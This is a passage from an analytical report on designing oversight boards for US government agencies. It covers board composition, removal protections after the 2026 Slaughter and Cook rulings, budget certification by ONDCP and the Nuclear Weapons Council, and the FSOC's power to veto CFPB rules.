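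Law professors disagree about what such ties do to an agency's independence. Gillian Metzger compares two articles on the subject in a 2011 review for Jotwell, a site where academics discuss recent scholarship. In one, Rachel Barkow says relationships with other agencies can help protect an agency from one-sided industry pressure. In the other, Lisa Bressman and Robert Thompson argue that duties to consult and collaborate, like those that created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, can give the President substantial influence over formally independent agencies, and that this influence is enough to satisfy demands for presidential control.

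Both arguments can be true of the same board. Industry capture would be harder because a bank would have to win over several regulators instead of one, but political capture would be easier for a president who had appointed most of them. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about the Treasury Secretary, who gained a place to press the President's agenda on other regulators and could justify doing so by the need to coordinate. The regulators can resist, but there had been no notable open resistance on the Council by late 2025.

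The Council's members have limited time for it. They have their own agencies to run, and the Council has to meet only four times a year. Members can delegate much of their authority to subordinates, but not their votes on the most important matters, and under the rules they should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid delegating. The Council is also cumbersome because it has fifteen members. Since 2020, smaller groups of members have worked outside it on stablecoins, money market funds and problems in the Treasury debt market.

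Members also have their own jurisdictions to protect. When the Council considered placing asset managers under the Federal Reserve's supervision, the industry and the SEC reportedly stopped the idea early. The SEC may have had sound reasons, but it was also defending its jurisdiction. Because agency heads meet repeatedly, they have an incentive to avoid criticising one another's agencies, lest they be criticised in return. Consistent with this, most of the recommendations to member agencies in the Council's annual reports are to monitor an issue or continue current policies.

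### Outsiders, affected groups and party balance

An outside member has no agency to defend. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has one voting outsider, the insurance expert, who serves for six years and can stay up to 18 months longer if the Senate has not confirmed a successor. But this member lacks an agency's staff, and the post's expenses come out of the Council's budget, over which the chair has much influence.

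A board made up entirely of outsiders can fail for other reasons. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is independent of the Energy Department, reviews safety at the department's weapons sites. According to GAO, several outside assessments found that the board's planning and effectiveness had deteriorated, largely because of "divisive and dysfunctional relationships" among its members.

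Seats for affected groups would bring in people who know the harm an agency's mistakes do. The three state regulators on the Financial Stability Oversight Council come closest to this, because their fellow state regulators choose them and the President has no role in the choice. But Congress gave them no vote. The member agencies can let the chair exclude them from discussions of confidential supervisory information, and the state regulators can see the Council's records only after signing an agreement on how to handle them. A group's representative with a vote would have more influence but could have a conflict of interest. For example, a seat for banks on a board that oversees a bank regulator would make industry capture easier.

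Party-balance rules limit how many members may belong to one party. Barkow concludes that traditional protections, including bipartisan membership, give an agency important insulation, but often not enough to withstand one-sided pressure from interest groups. A president who chooses every member can comply by appointing people from the other party who share the president's views. The rule would probably work better if the other party's leaders chose that party's members.

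The money market case shows how a coordination board can bypass these rules, because the SEC's other commissioners had no seat on the Council. It is unclear whether party balance mattered, since a single-party commission might also have refused. But if a legislature relies on the other members of a bipartisan commission to restrain its head, it loses that restraint when it seats only the head on a board.

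If the members elected the chair, the chair would answer to them, and a majority could replace a chair who kept items off the agenda. The Nuclear Weapons Council's vote on who presides is a limited version of this. However, an elected chair could have less authority over the other agencies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Treasury Secretary is arguably best placed to lead the financial regulators because the regulators are supposed to be equals. Electing the chair also changes little if one superior can tell most of the members how to vote.

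### When ten members can count as one

Ten members are more likely than one to notice a mistake, but only if they do not all miss the same things. If each independently has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a serious error in an agency's plan, the probability that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If all ten rely on the same briefing and reason in the same way, the probability stays at 30 per cent.

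Most boards fall in between. If n equally accurate members make errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of their judgements is as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8. Adding ten more of the same kind raises it only to 1.9, and it can never exceed 2, however many are added. Adding one outsider to the original ten, with errors unrelated to theirs, raises it to about 2.2. These figures are illustrative, since the correlation on a real board is hard to measure, but they suggest that a designer should look for members who make different errors before adding more of the same kind.

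Members can come to similar judgements without being told to. A president tends to choose like-minded people, which the Congressional Research Service offers as one explanation for the Council's consensus. Regulators appointed by an earlier president weaken this effect while they remain in office. Members who draw on their own agencies' data and staff are also less likely to repeat one another's mistakes than members who all read the same package, such as the one the Nuclear Weapons Council's committees provide.

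A board's rules can also require each member to take a position. The U.S. Code requires each voting member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council to sign a statement when the Council sends Congress its annual report. The member must either affirm that the Council, the government and private firms are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or set out what else they should do. A member of the Nuclear Weapons Council who disagrees with a budget assessment must explain why in writing, and the explanation goes to Congress with the assessment. Such rules make it harder for a member to hide behind a consensus, though they would reveal more if members had to write down their views before discussing them.

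Different backgrounds and signed statements do little to keep members independent when a superior gives an order. Under the U.S. Code, the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council is also the Defense Secretary's principal adviser on acquisition, and the other Pentagon members work under the Secretary too. Once the Secretary has decided a question, the Council may contain only two opinions on it, the Pentagon's and the NNSA's. If the President has decided it, there may be only one, because the Energy Secretary, whose department includes the NNSA, also answers to the President.

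## Appointment, removal and quorum

Board members are more willing to contradict a president who cannot dismiss them for it. Congress has traditionally tried to protect them through fixed and staggered terms, Senate consent, for-cause removal protections, party limits and quorum rules. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the for-cause protection at one agency, and its reasoning probably applies to dozens of others.

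### The traditional tools

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had most of these protections. According to *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, the President appoints the FTC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent for staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. The FTC's statute also let the President dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

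Staggered terms end in different years, so a new president cannot replace the whole board at once. If a board has n seats and its members serve T years, an average of 4n/T seats open up during a four-year presidency. That works out to about 2.9 of the FTC's five seats, but only two of the seven on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, where terms last 14 years. A one-term president can expect to choose most of the FTC but not most of the governors, unless some resign early. Long terms slow political capture, but they also keep a lazy or captured member in office longer.

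Senate consent makes it harder to appoint unqualified loyalists, though a president can sometimes avoid it by using acting officials. Mondaq's *Senate Sends Levenbach Nomination To Be CFPB Director Back To President* describes how Russell Vought, the White House budget director, remained acting head of the CFPB. An acting head may stay while a nomination is pending and for 210 days after the Senate returns it. In November 2025 Trump nominated an official with no background in consumer protection, which observers widely saw as a way to keep Vought in place. The Senate returned the nomination in January 2026, so Vought could stay until August. The law on acting officials does not cover seats on the multi-member boards that run independent agencies, so those seats stay empty, and the greater danger is that a board will have too few members to act.

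A limit on how many board members may come from one party does not require the president to fill the remaining seats. At most five members of the Postal Service's Board of Governors may come from the same party. Heckman and Wagner (2026) reported in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* that the Trump administration had submitted only Republican nominees by July 2026.

A quorum rule prevents one or two remaining members from acting for the whole board. It also means that vacancies can shut the board down, as happened to the IRS Oversight Board. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between workers and employers, needs three members for a quorum. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Senate Restores NLRB Quorum*, it lost its quorum in January 2025 and could not issue rulings for nearly 12 months, while its backlog of cases grew.

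The other protections largely depend on for-cause removal, because a 14-year term does little to protect a member if the President can end it at any time. But for-cause removal makes it harder to dismiss a member whom an industry has won over.

### Trump v. Slaughter

For-cause removal rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner appointed by President Hoover, two years into a seven-year term without stating a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power, because it mainly assisted Congress and the courts in ways the Court called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

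The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no fault, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued, though Bedoya later resigned. A district court ruled for Slaughter, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order because it considered *Humphrey's* decisive. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case.

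Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a majority of six. He reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the President, and they do so only if the President can dismiss them. He relied on debates in 1789 in which, as he read them, the First Congress accepted that the President could dismiss department heads. He also relied on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 decision that upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

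The majority considered the FTC to be executive because the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power, but said that an agency exercises such power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

Some oversight boards may fall outside that description. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A board that only inspects an agency and reports to Congress therefore has a good argument for keeping for-cause protection. The argument is weaker for a board that can cancel an agency's rules, since such a board helps decide which rules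 bind the public. Congress may have to choose between giving board members secure tenure and strong powers.

The majority also doubted that independence benefits the public. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility", and argued that agencies free of the President often become more subservient to Congress. Voters can punish a president for an agency's failures, but they cannot vote out its commissioners. This objection is stronger against boards that run agencies than against boards that only watch them, because a watched agency still has a head who can take the blame, and the board may help voters learn what went wrong.

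Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the Constitution contains no provision on removal, that the framers did not debate it at their convention, and that later writers held more varied views than the majority admitted. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Roberts replied that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement valid. The Court had rejected the legislative veto in 1983, although Congress had by then written nearly 300 such vetoes into law.

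Sotomayor also asked why the majority's reasoning should spare the Federal Reserve and might spare specialist courts such as the Tax Court, whose status the majority left undecided. She predicted that "chaos will follow". The ABA Journal reports that she expected the ruling to upset the structure of agencies including the SEC. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but shared one of her concerns. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that he warned that the President now also controls the legislative and judicial powers Congress gave these agencies, and that he wanted those powers returned to Congress and the courts.

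The ruling directly ended protection from removal only for FTC commissioners. But dozens of other agencies have similar provisions, which the Congressional Research Service says are on "precarious legal footing".

### Trump v. Cook

In August 2025 a federal housing official accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. Trump announced her dismissal within days. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

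The government argued that only the President could judge what counted as cause, and that even if courts could review his decision, the standard was very low. The majority rejected both arguments. A valid cause must show that a governor is unfit for the post, and cannot be an excuse to install someone "more congenial". Roberts reasoned that governors would otherwise know they could be removed for any past misstep, and that this would influence their votes.

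The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook met that standard. It ruled for her because Trump had not followed the procedure the statute required. She was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.

The Court justified the Federal Reserve's exemption from *Slaughter* by comparing it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free from presidential control. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve was the only exception so far, and courts might look for similar historical precedents when other agencies claimed an exemption. Few oversight boards could find such a precedent. Under *Cook*, members of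 a board that kept for-cause protection could ask a court to keep them in office while they challenged a dismissal.

### What Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress can still limit a president's influence over commissions. Most restrain the president by making a regulator less able to act. Applied to an oversight board, they can have the opposite effect, because a board that cannot act may leave the agency free of its oversight.

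The Senate can disable a regulatory commission that needs a quorum by refusing to confirm the President's nominees, which makes political capture of the commission less useful. But if an agency may proceed when its oversight board lacks a quorum, a president can prevent oversight by dismissing enough board members. Congress could require a quorum for the board's formal decisions but let any remaining member inspect the agency and report. It could also make the agency's most dangerous decisions wait until the board has a quorum.

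The President's party usually holds only a bare majority of a commission's seats, so a supermajority rule can require at least one vote from outside that party. This guards against one-party control but makes deadlock more likely. The rule's effect after a dismissal depends on its wording. Suppose a board has three members from the President's party and two from the other, and the President dismisses the two. The remaining three cannot act if the law requires four votes, but they can if it requires two thirds of the members then serving.

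The Senate's power to reject nominees also survives, and Congress can extend it to lower-ranking officials. This power can prevent a president from filling a board with allies, but it does not protect members once they are confirmed. If the Senate confirms nobody, the board may lapse.

Congress could divide an agency's powers among several agencies. Like a board of several regulators, this makes industry capture harder but does little against a president who can dismiss all the agencies' heads. It also makes gaps and disputes about who is responsible more likely. Congress could instead withdraw powers it had delegated. A captured agency could then do less harm, but conduct that needed regulation might go unregulated. Gorsuch expected a president to veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

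### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether American counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. It can investigate and recommend changes but cannot order them. Congress created the board after the 9/11 Commission recommended one and rewrote its statute in 2007.

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* describes a board of five members with six-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. Only the chair works full time. The others are paid by the day, and the law limits how many days they may work each year. In 2023 the board had 25 staff and a budget of $12.3 million to oversee counterterrorism work that cost an estimated $175 billion in 2018. Only one member had ever served a full six years, and most had left after about three. The board had often lacked a quorum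 even before 2025.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and Trump dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). He also dismissed a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join their lawsuit. This left at most two of the five members, too few for a quorum.

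The statute does not specify whether the President can dismiss members at will. The district court nevertheless found the dismissals unlawful because at-will removal conflicted with the board's design as a nonpartisan expert body, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Judge Reggie Walton wrote that at-will removal would make members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

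In July 2025 a panel of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. It said that any limit Congress places on the President's removal power must be explicit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*. The court later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Government, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

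The D.C. Circuit was hearing the case again by 17 November 2026, when *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported the members' argument. Their lawyer told the judges that Congress had shown its intent by moving the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting the clause in the original 2004 law that said members served at the President's pleasure. The Justice Department had argued in 2025 that members had no clear protection from removal, and that Congress was unlikely to have created one when it rewrote the statute (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025).

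The outcome may affect other agencies, as James (2026) notes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. If the judges find that the statute protects members from removal, they may have to decide whether that protection is constitutional after *Slaughter*; otherwise, they can leave that question open. The board has a better argument for this protection than the FTC, because it does not write rules for companies or punish them. An explicit for-cause clause would have avoided the argument over what Congress intended.

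Because of the delay, even a victory would probably come too late to return Felten to the board. His term ended in January 2025, and the law lets members stay for only one year after their terms end. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028.

### What else can protect an agency

Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* argues that lawyers focus too narrowly on three marks of independence: for-cause removal, a multi-member structure, and exemption from White House cost-benefit review of rules. She thinks other features, which she calls "equalizing factors", are often just as important in guarding against one-sided pressure.

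A Jotwell review of Barkow's paper describes the features in the table below. Barkow wrote long before *Slaughter*, so the second column is an inference from the ruling.

| Feature | Position after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|
| The agency sends its budget request directly to Congress | The Court did not address this, but a president could dismiss leaders who ask for too much |
| Leaders must have certain expertise | This limits whom a president can appoint, but does not protect them afterwards |
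| Leaders may not work for regulated companies after they leave | The ruling does not affect this |
| Federal agencies share powers to make or enforce rules | One president may be able to dismiss the heads of all of them |
| State agencies share those powers | This survives best, because a president cannot dismiss state officials |
| The agency gives information directly to the public | Leaders who fear dismissal may publish less |
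| Advocacy groups work with the agency or have a role in it | Outside groups can still speak freely, but leaders may ignore them |

Barkow compared two consumer agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission relied on traditional protections and, according to the review, was notoriously ineffective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, then new, had several of the other features, and the reviewer hoped it would do better. Two agencies are too few to separate the effects of design from other causes.

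Barkow was mainly concerned with pressure from industry, and the CFPB's later history also shows that her features offer less protection against a president who controls the agency's leadership. The Supreme Court ended for-cause protection for the bureau's director in 2020. By early 2026 Vought, as acting head, had said that he aimed to close the bureau, and the administration had tried to lay off more than 1,400 employees, though litigation had delayed the layoffs.

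### Independence as a legal duty in the European Union

EU countries must give their data protection authorities the kind of independence that *Slaughter* forbids at the FTC. These authorities enforce privacy law against companies and public bodies, and their heads sit on the European Data Protection Board. The General Data Protection Regulation (2016) requires them to act with "complete independence" and forbids their members from taking instructions from anyone. Members serve for at least four years. A country may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

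In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice answered the objection that independent oversight bodies lack democratic control. It held that parliaments can still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require it to report to them, while courts review its decisions. It also noted that a government may have its own interest in how an authority applies the law, for instance because the government itself holds personal data.

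A government might try to get around limits on dismissal by abolishing the office. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, ending the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014) the Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, because officials who fear losing their posts early may comply with politicians' wishes in advance. Roberts made a similar argument about Federal Reserve governors in *Cook*. A US Congress allied with the president could likewise use its power to reorganise agencies to remove members it dislikes. The EU's rule prevents removal by reorganisation, but a country may then have to wait for the end of a term to replace a head who enforces the law weakly.

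## Review of the agency's budget

Even an overseer whose members lack secure tenure can influence an agency through its budget. American agencies start planning a budget about two years before it takes effect. An agency's request usually goes first to its department and then to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's request to Congress. An overseer can intervene at several points in this process.

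| Stage | What the overseer can do | What limits the power |
|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | Tell the agency which programmes to fund | The guidance may arrive too late |
| Draft request | Certify that the request is adequate, or refuse to | OMB and the President can still change the figures |
| Request to Congress | Send Congress a rival request | Congress can ignore it |
| After Congress votes | Approve or block transfers between programmes | Small transfers may need no approval |
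| Spending | Refuse funds, or restrict when and how the agency uses them | The law may guarantee the agency its money |

Congress can refuse funds to most agencies. The SEC has a similar power over the audit regulator, whose annual budget needs SEC approval. Most other overseers have only the weaker powers in the table. The most formal of these is budget certification, a finding on whether a proposed budget is adequate for a stated purpose.

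### Drug control and the power to certify

The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) has the longest record of budget certification. It is a White House office run by a single director, whom the President can dismiss at will, so it is not a board. But Congress later gave the Nuclear Weapons Council a similar task.

Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*, the ONDCP director issues a national drug strategy and, by 1 July each year, recommends which parts of it each agency should fund. Agencies must show ONDCP their draft drug budgets before they submit them to OMB. If the director finds a draft inadequate, the agency receives a list of funding levels and initiatives that would make it adequate. The agency must include these in its request to OMB, with a statement of how any changes affect its other work. The director then reviews the final request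 and either certifies to Congress that the funding is sufficient or "decertifies" the request.

Congress now receives the ONDCP director's original guidance, list of changes and decision every year, so it can see what an agency resisted even when ONDCP eventually approved its budget. Before a 2018 law, Congress received these documents only after a decertification.

ONDCP also has powers over money that Congress has already voted. An agency needs the director's approval before it asks Congress to move more than $5 million, or 10 per cent of a programme or account. If the director does not respond within 30 days, the request counts as approved, and the agency can appeal a refusal to the President. The director can also issue a fund control notice, which restricts when an agency spends money and on which activities. A notice cannot contradict a specific appropriation. Officials who disobey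 a notice can lose their jobs, but only if the head of their own agency decides to discipline them.

GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) examined how certification worked for the 1999 budget. ONDCP reviewed requests from 14 departments and agencies and certified 13, including three that had not submitted complete drug budgets. Its staff relied on a collective opinion about whether the funding was sufficient, not a technical analysis.

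GAO studied four agencies in detail. ONDCP asked the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Customs Service to put more money into certain programmes, such as border security. Both agencies lowered their total requests between summer and autumn, by $82 million and $71 million respectively, but ONDCP still certified their departments' budgets. Both requests remained above the previous year's funding, and ONDCP officials told GAO that a range of totals could be adequate if core programmes had enough money.

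ONDCP made a stronger demand of the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, drafting a decertification letter that asked for at least $450 million more for treatment and prevention. After two meetings, the agency's parent department added about $192 million, and ONDCP certified the budget about a week later. OMB then approved extra money to expand treatment but removed all increases for the agency's mental health programmes.

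The Pentagon planned to spend $809 million on drug control, and ONDCP wanted $141 million more. Defense Secretary William Cohen at first refused, saying that the increase was excessive and that the Pentagon needed new legal authority for some of the work in the Andes. ONDCP decertified the budget in November 1997, which Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997) described as unprecedented criticism of an agency by the drug office. ONDCP then appealed to OMB and the President. The Pentagon's final request was $883 million, including about $75 million for programmes that ONDCP had named, just over half of the increase it had sought. Decertification may not have been the only reason for the increase, because the Pentagon had indicated in September that it might add money later.

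GAO concluded that certification had not increased the proposed drug budgets of three of the four agencies. Congress later increased all four.

When GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) appeared, ONDCP had only ever decertified one budget, the Pentagon's. ONDCP officials said the power still gave them valuable leverage in negotiations. The dispute over treatment funding supports their claim, since the department added money after ONDCP prepared to decertify its budget. But an overseer could also avoid decertifying budgets by accepting whatever agencies offered, which is closer to what happened in the Drug Enforcement Administration and Customs cases.

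GAO also surveyed six agencies in 2011. At least four found the process somewhat or very effective at identifying priorities, ensuring sufficient resources or recording drug spending. But officials at five said ONDCP's guidance was not the only influence on their priorities, usually because OMB or their own department made the decisions. Some added that the guidance arrived too late to affect their first drafts. In 1993, GAO's *ONDCP Reauthorization* had found that ONDCP could not certify budgets at the programme, agency and department levels, as the law envisaged, partly because it had too few staff to cover all three.

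Certification also requires a standard of adequacy, and an overseer that writes its own standard can lose the power to certify by failing to write one. ONDCP's standard is its own strategy. It issued none for 2017 or 2018, and GAO's December 2019 report, *Drug Control*, concluded that it therefore could not certify budgets as the law required. Officials partly blamed the lack of a Senate-confirmed director, although acting directors had been in charge. They based their guidance on other documents, including policy statements the President had made as a candidate.

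The 2026 strategy was published on 4 May, about three months after the legal deadline and a month after the President's budget request for 2027, so agencies had prepared their requests before they could read it. According to Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *Funding the 2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (2026), the strategy promised wider access to addiction treatment while the budget moved in the opposite direction. This is an advocacy group's judgement, but it illustrates the main weakness of certification, which is that the President can ignore the overseer's priorities.

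ONDCP also grades how well agencies follow its budget procedures. Under the scale in ONDCP's *FY 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2025), an agency that falls short on one or two reporting requirements receives a "medium" grade. An agency could therefore earn the highest grade for supplying its data correctly even if it requested too little money.

### The Nuclear Weapons Council and the dispute of 2020

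Pentagon officials hold five of the six seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council. Even before 2020, the U.S. Code (2018) made the council responsible for "coordinating and approving" the NNSA's annual budget proposals.

The Council's power of approval did not settle a disagreement within the administration in early 2020 over the NNSA's 2021 budget. The NNSA's head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, wanted about $20 billion, while OMB and the Energy Secretary, Dan Brouillette, reportedly favoured less. After senior Republicans in Congress supported her, President Trump requested $19.8 billion, about $3 billion more than the NNSA had received for 2020.

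The Senate's armed services committee then proposed letting the Council change the NNSA's budget request before it reached OMB. Brouillette objected. Congress adopted a weaker version in the defence law for 2021, which added a review of whether the request was adequate, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

Under the U.S. Code's *Review of adequacy of nuclear weapons budget*, the Energy Secretary must show the Council the NNSA's request before sending it to OMB. If the Council finds the request inadequate, the Secretary must attach the Council's preferred funding levels and initiatives as an appendix, and may add comments. Congress later receives the appendix. Unlike the head of a drug control agency, the Secretary does not have to put the overseer's figures into the request itself.

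The U.S. Code also requires the Council to report to Congress, within 30 days of the President's budget, on whether the NNSA's plans and budget would let the agency meet its legal requirements for producing plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. This is a more concrete test than whether a budget serves a broad strategy. The commander of the nuclear forces, who sits on the Council, assesses the budget separately. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must send that assessment to Congress unchanged, so the other Council members cannot suppress it.

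The law does not require the Council to publish its findings, so outsiders cannot easily count how often it has found a budget request inadequate. The Council can also leave budget decisions out of its twice-yearly updates to Congress until the President has submitted the budget.

The Council judges whether the NNSA's request is adequate for the Defense Department's objectives, a standard that favours higher spending. Most of its members represent the Defense Department, which needs the warheads, while the Energy Department has to request the money to make them. These members therefore have good reason to notice a shortage of funds but less reason to look for waste.

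### A rival request from the tax board

Congress required the President to send it the budget request that the IRS Oversight Board had approved, without revisions by OMB or anyone else, along with the President's own request. Legislators could then compare what the board thought the IRS needed with what the President proposed.

The board repeatedly asked for more money for the tax service than the President did, but Congress usually provided less than the board requested. Between 2010 and 2015, Congress cut the service's annual funding from about $12.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The board's requests did not prevent these cuts, though the cuts might have been larger without them.

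By 2015 the board had suspended operations because it had too few members for a quorum. Even with both ex officio members, it needed at least three appointed members, and presidents and the Senate had not filled enough of the vacancies left when members' terms ended. Congress had not repealed the board's powers, but it no longer received a budget request that the board had approved.

The tax service continued to seek and spend money during the lapse. In 2022 Congress granted it about $80 billion over ten years in addition to its annual funding, though there was no working board to review its plans. If the law had made part of the service's funding depend on the board's approval, the administration would have had more reason to fill the seats. But that condition would also have let senators cut the service's funding by refusing to confirm members.

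### An agency outside annual appropriations

Budget review is much weaker when an agency does not need Congress to approve its funding each year. The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve provides it, up to a legal limit. The law also exempts this money from review by the congressional appropriations committees. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement seven to two in 2024.

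The bureau is protected because it keeps its access to the Federal Reserve's money unless Congress changes the law, whereas most agencies lose their annual funding if Congress does nothing. Congress changed the law in July 2025, lowering the limit on that money from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

This arrangement protects the bureau from legislators, but not from a director who does not want the money. In February 2025 Vought, as acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because its reserves were sufficient. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the bureau only from profits, and that it had none. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

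An independent board with the power to certify the bureau's budget could have told Congress whether that request was adequate, but it could not have made Vought ask for more. OMB was unlikely to challenge the request because Vought was also its director.

### Who pays for the overseer

Overseers usually have tiny budgets compared with the agencies they review. ONDCP (2026) puts its operating budget for 2025 at $21.785 million. ONDCP's *FY 2025 Budget Highlights* (2024) lists the President's request for drug control agencies that year as $44.5 billion, about 2,000 times as much. An overseer this small cannot check every programme and has to rely heavily on figures that agencies supply.

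ONDCP also depends on the President for its own budget request. The 2027 request kept the office's operating budget at $21.785 million, the same as in the previous two years. It included no money in ONDCP's accounts for two sets of drug control programmes that had received about $435 million in 2026. As a safeguard, the law requires that Congress receive a separate statement of what the office needs, based on the director's good-faith assessment, whenever the director submits a budget request for ONDCP to the President or OMB. However, a director whom the President can dismiss may be reluctant to contradict the official request.

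The Nuclear Weapons Council relies on the Defense and Energy Departments for staff and administrative services. The U.S. Code requires the departments to provide what is "necessary", but they could still weaken the Council's work by lending it too few people or inexperienced ones. For several years Congress funded the tax board through the tax service's appropriation but reserved a minimum of about $2 million for the board, which made it harder for the service to punish the board by cutting its funding.

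An industry can also threaten a board's funding. A levy on large financial companies funds the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which gives those companies a reason to lobby for a smaller levy.

Congress could instead guarantee a board a fixed share of the agency's budget. A board that received 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion budget would have $10 million, and neither the agency nor the President could reduce that share alone. But the board's budget would grow with the agency's, so the board would gain from supporting the agency's growth.

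### When budget review constrains an agency

Budget review is most likely to constrain an agency that cannot get its money without the overseer's consent. The SEC has this power over the audit regulator. ONDCP has a narrower version, which covers transfers of funds, but an agency can proceed if the director does not answer within 30 days. Certification is weaker because it depends on persuading OMB, the President or Congress. It worked best when ONDCP asked for specific sums and was willing to take the dispute further, as it did with the Pentagon.

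If officials can disregard the overseer, its budget review may add little except work. The Drug Enforcement Administration had to submit the same budget in one format to its own department and in another to the Office of National Drug Control Policy. Customs staff spent two to three weeks separating drug spending from the rest of their budget. This work can still be useful if it shows Congress what the government spends on drug control, but it does not by itself change an agency's priorities.

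Budget review can also turn an overseer into an advocate for the agency's growth. ONDCP and the Nuclear Weapons Council formally decide only whether a budget is adequate, and neither has to certify that a request is no larger than necessary. The tax board could have recommended less than the President, but usually recommended more. An overseer may be right that the agency needs money, since the tax service, for example, cannot audit more returns without staff. But an overseer that has spent years defending the agency's budget may find it harder to criticise how the agency spends it, which is one way agency capture happens.

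Congress could reduce this bias by requiring an overseer to identify programmes to cut as well as programmes to expand. The nuclear law already gives the Council a limited alternative to higher spending. If the NNSA's plans and budget will not let it produce the required number of plutonium pits, the Council can propose changing the requirement.

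## Power to stay, veto or override decisions

A veto applies to a decision an agency has already made, while a budget overseer influences what the agency can afford to do next year. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can cancel the CFPB's rules but never has, whereas the European Data Protection Board has repeatedly made Ireland's privacy regulator change its decisions. The two boards differ in who can start a case, how many votes they need and what happens if they do nothing.

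### How the Council can cancel a rule

Under section 5513 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a member agency that wants the Council to veto a CFPB rule must try in good faith to settle the matter with the CFPB and file a petition within ten days of the rule's publication. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website, the petition appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and goes to the banking committees of both houses of Congress.

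The statute's paragraphs conflict on who can grant a 90-day stay, but reading them to require a two-thirds vote makes little practical sense. Members can vote for a stay only after their agencies have formally found the rule dangerous, so the Council would have to finish much of its review before it could get more time for that review. Two 2017 commentaries, Credit Slips' *CFPB Arbitration Rulemaking* and a post by Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, assumed that the chair could grant a stay alone.

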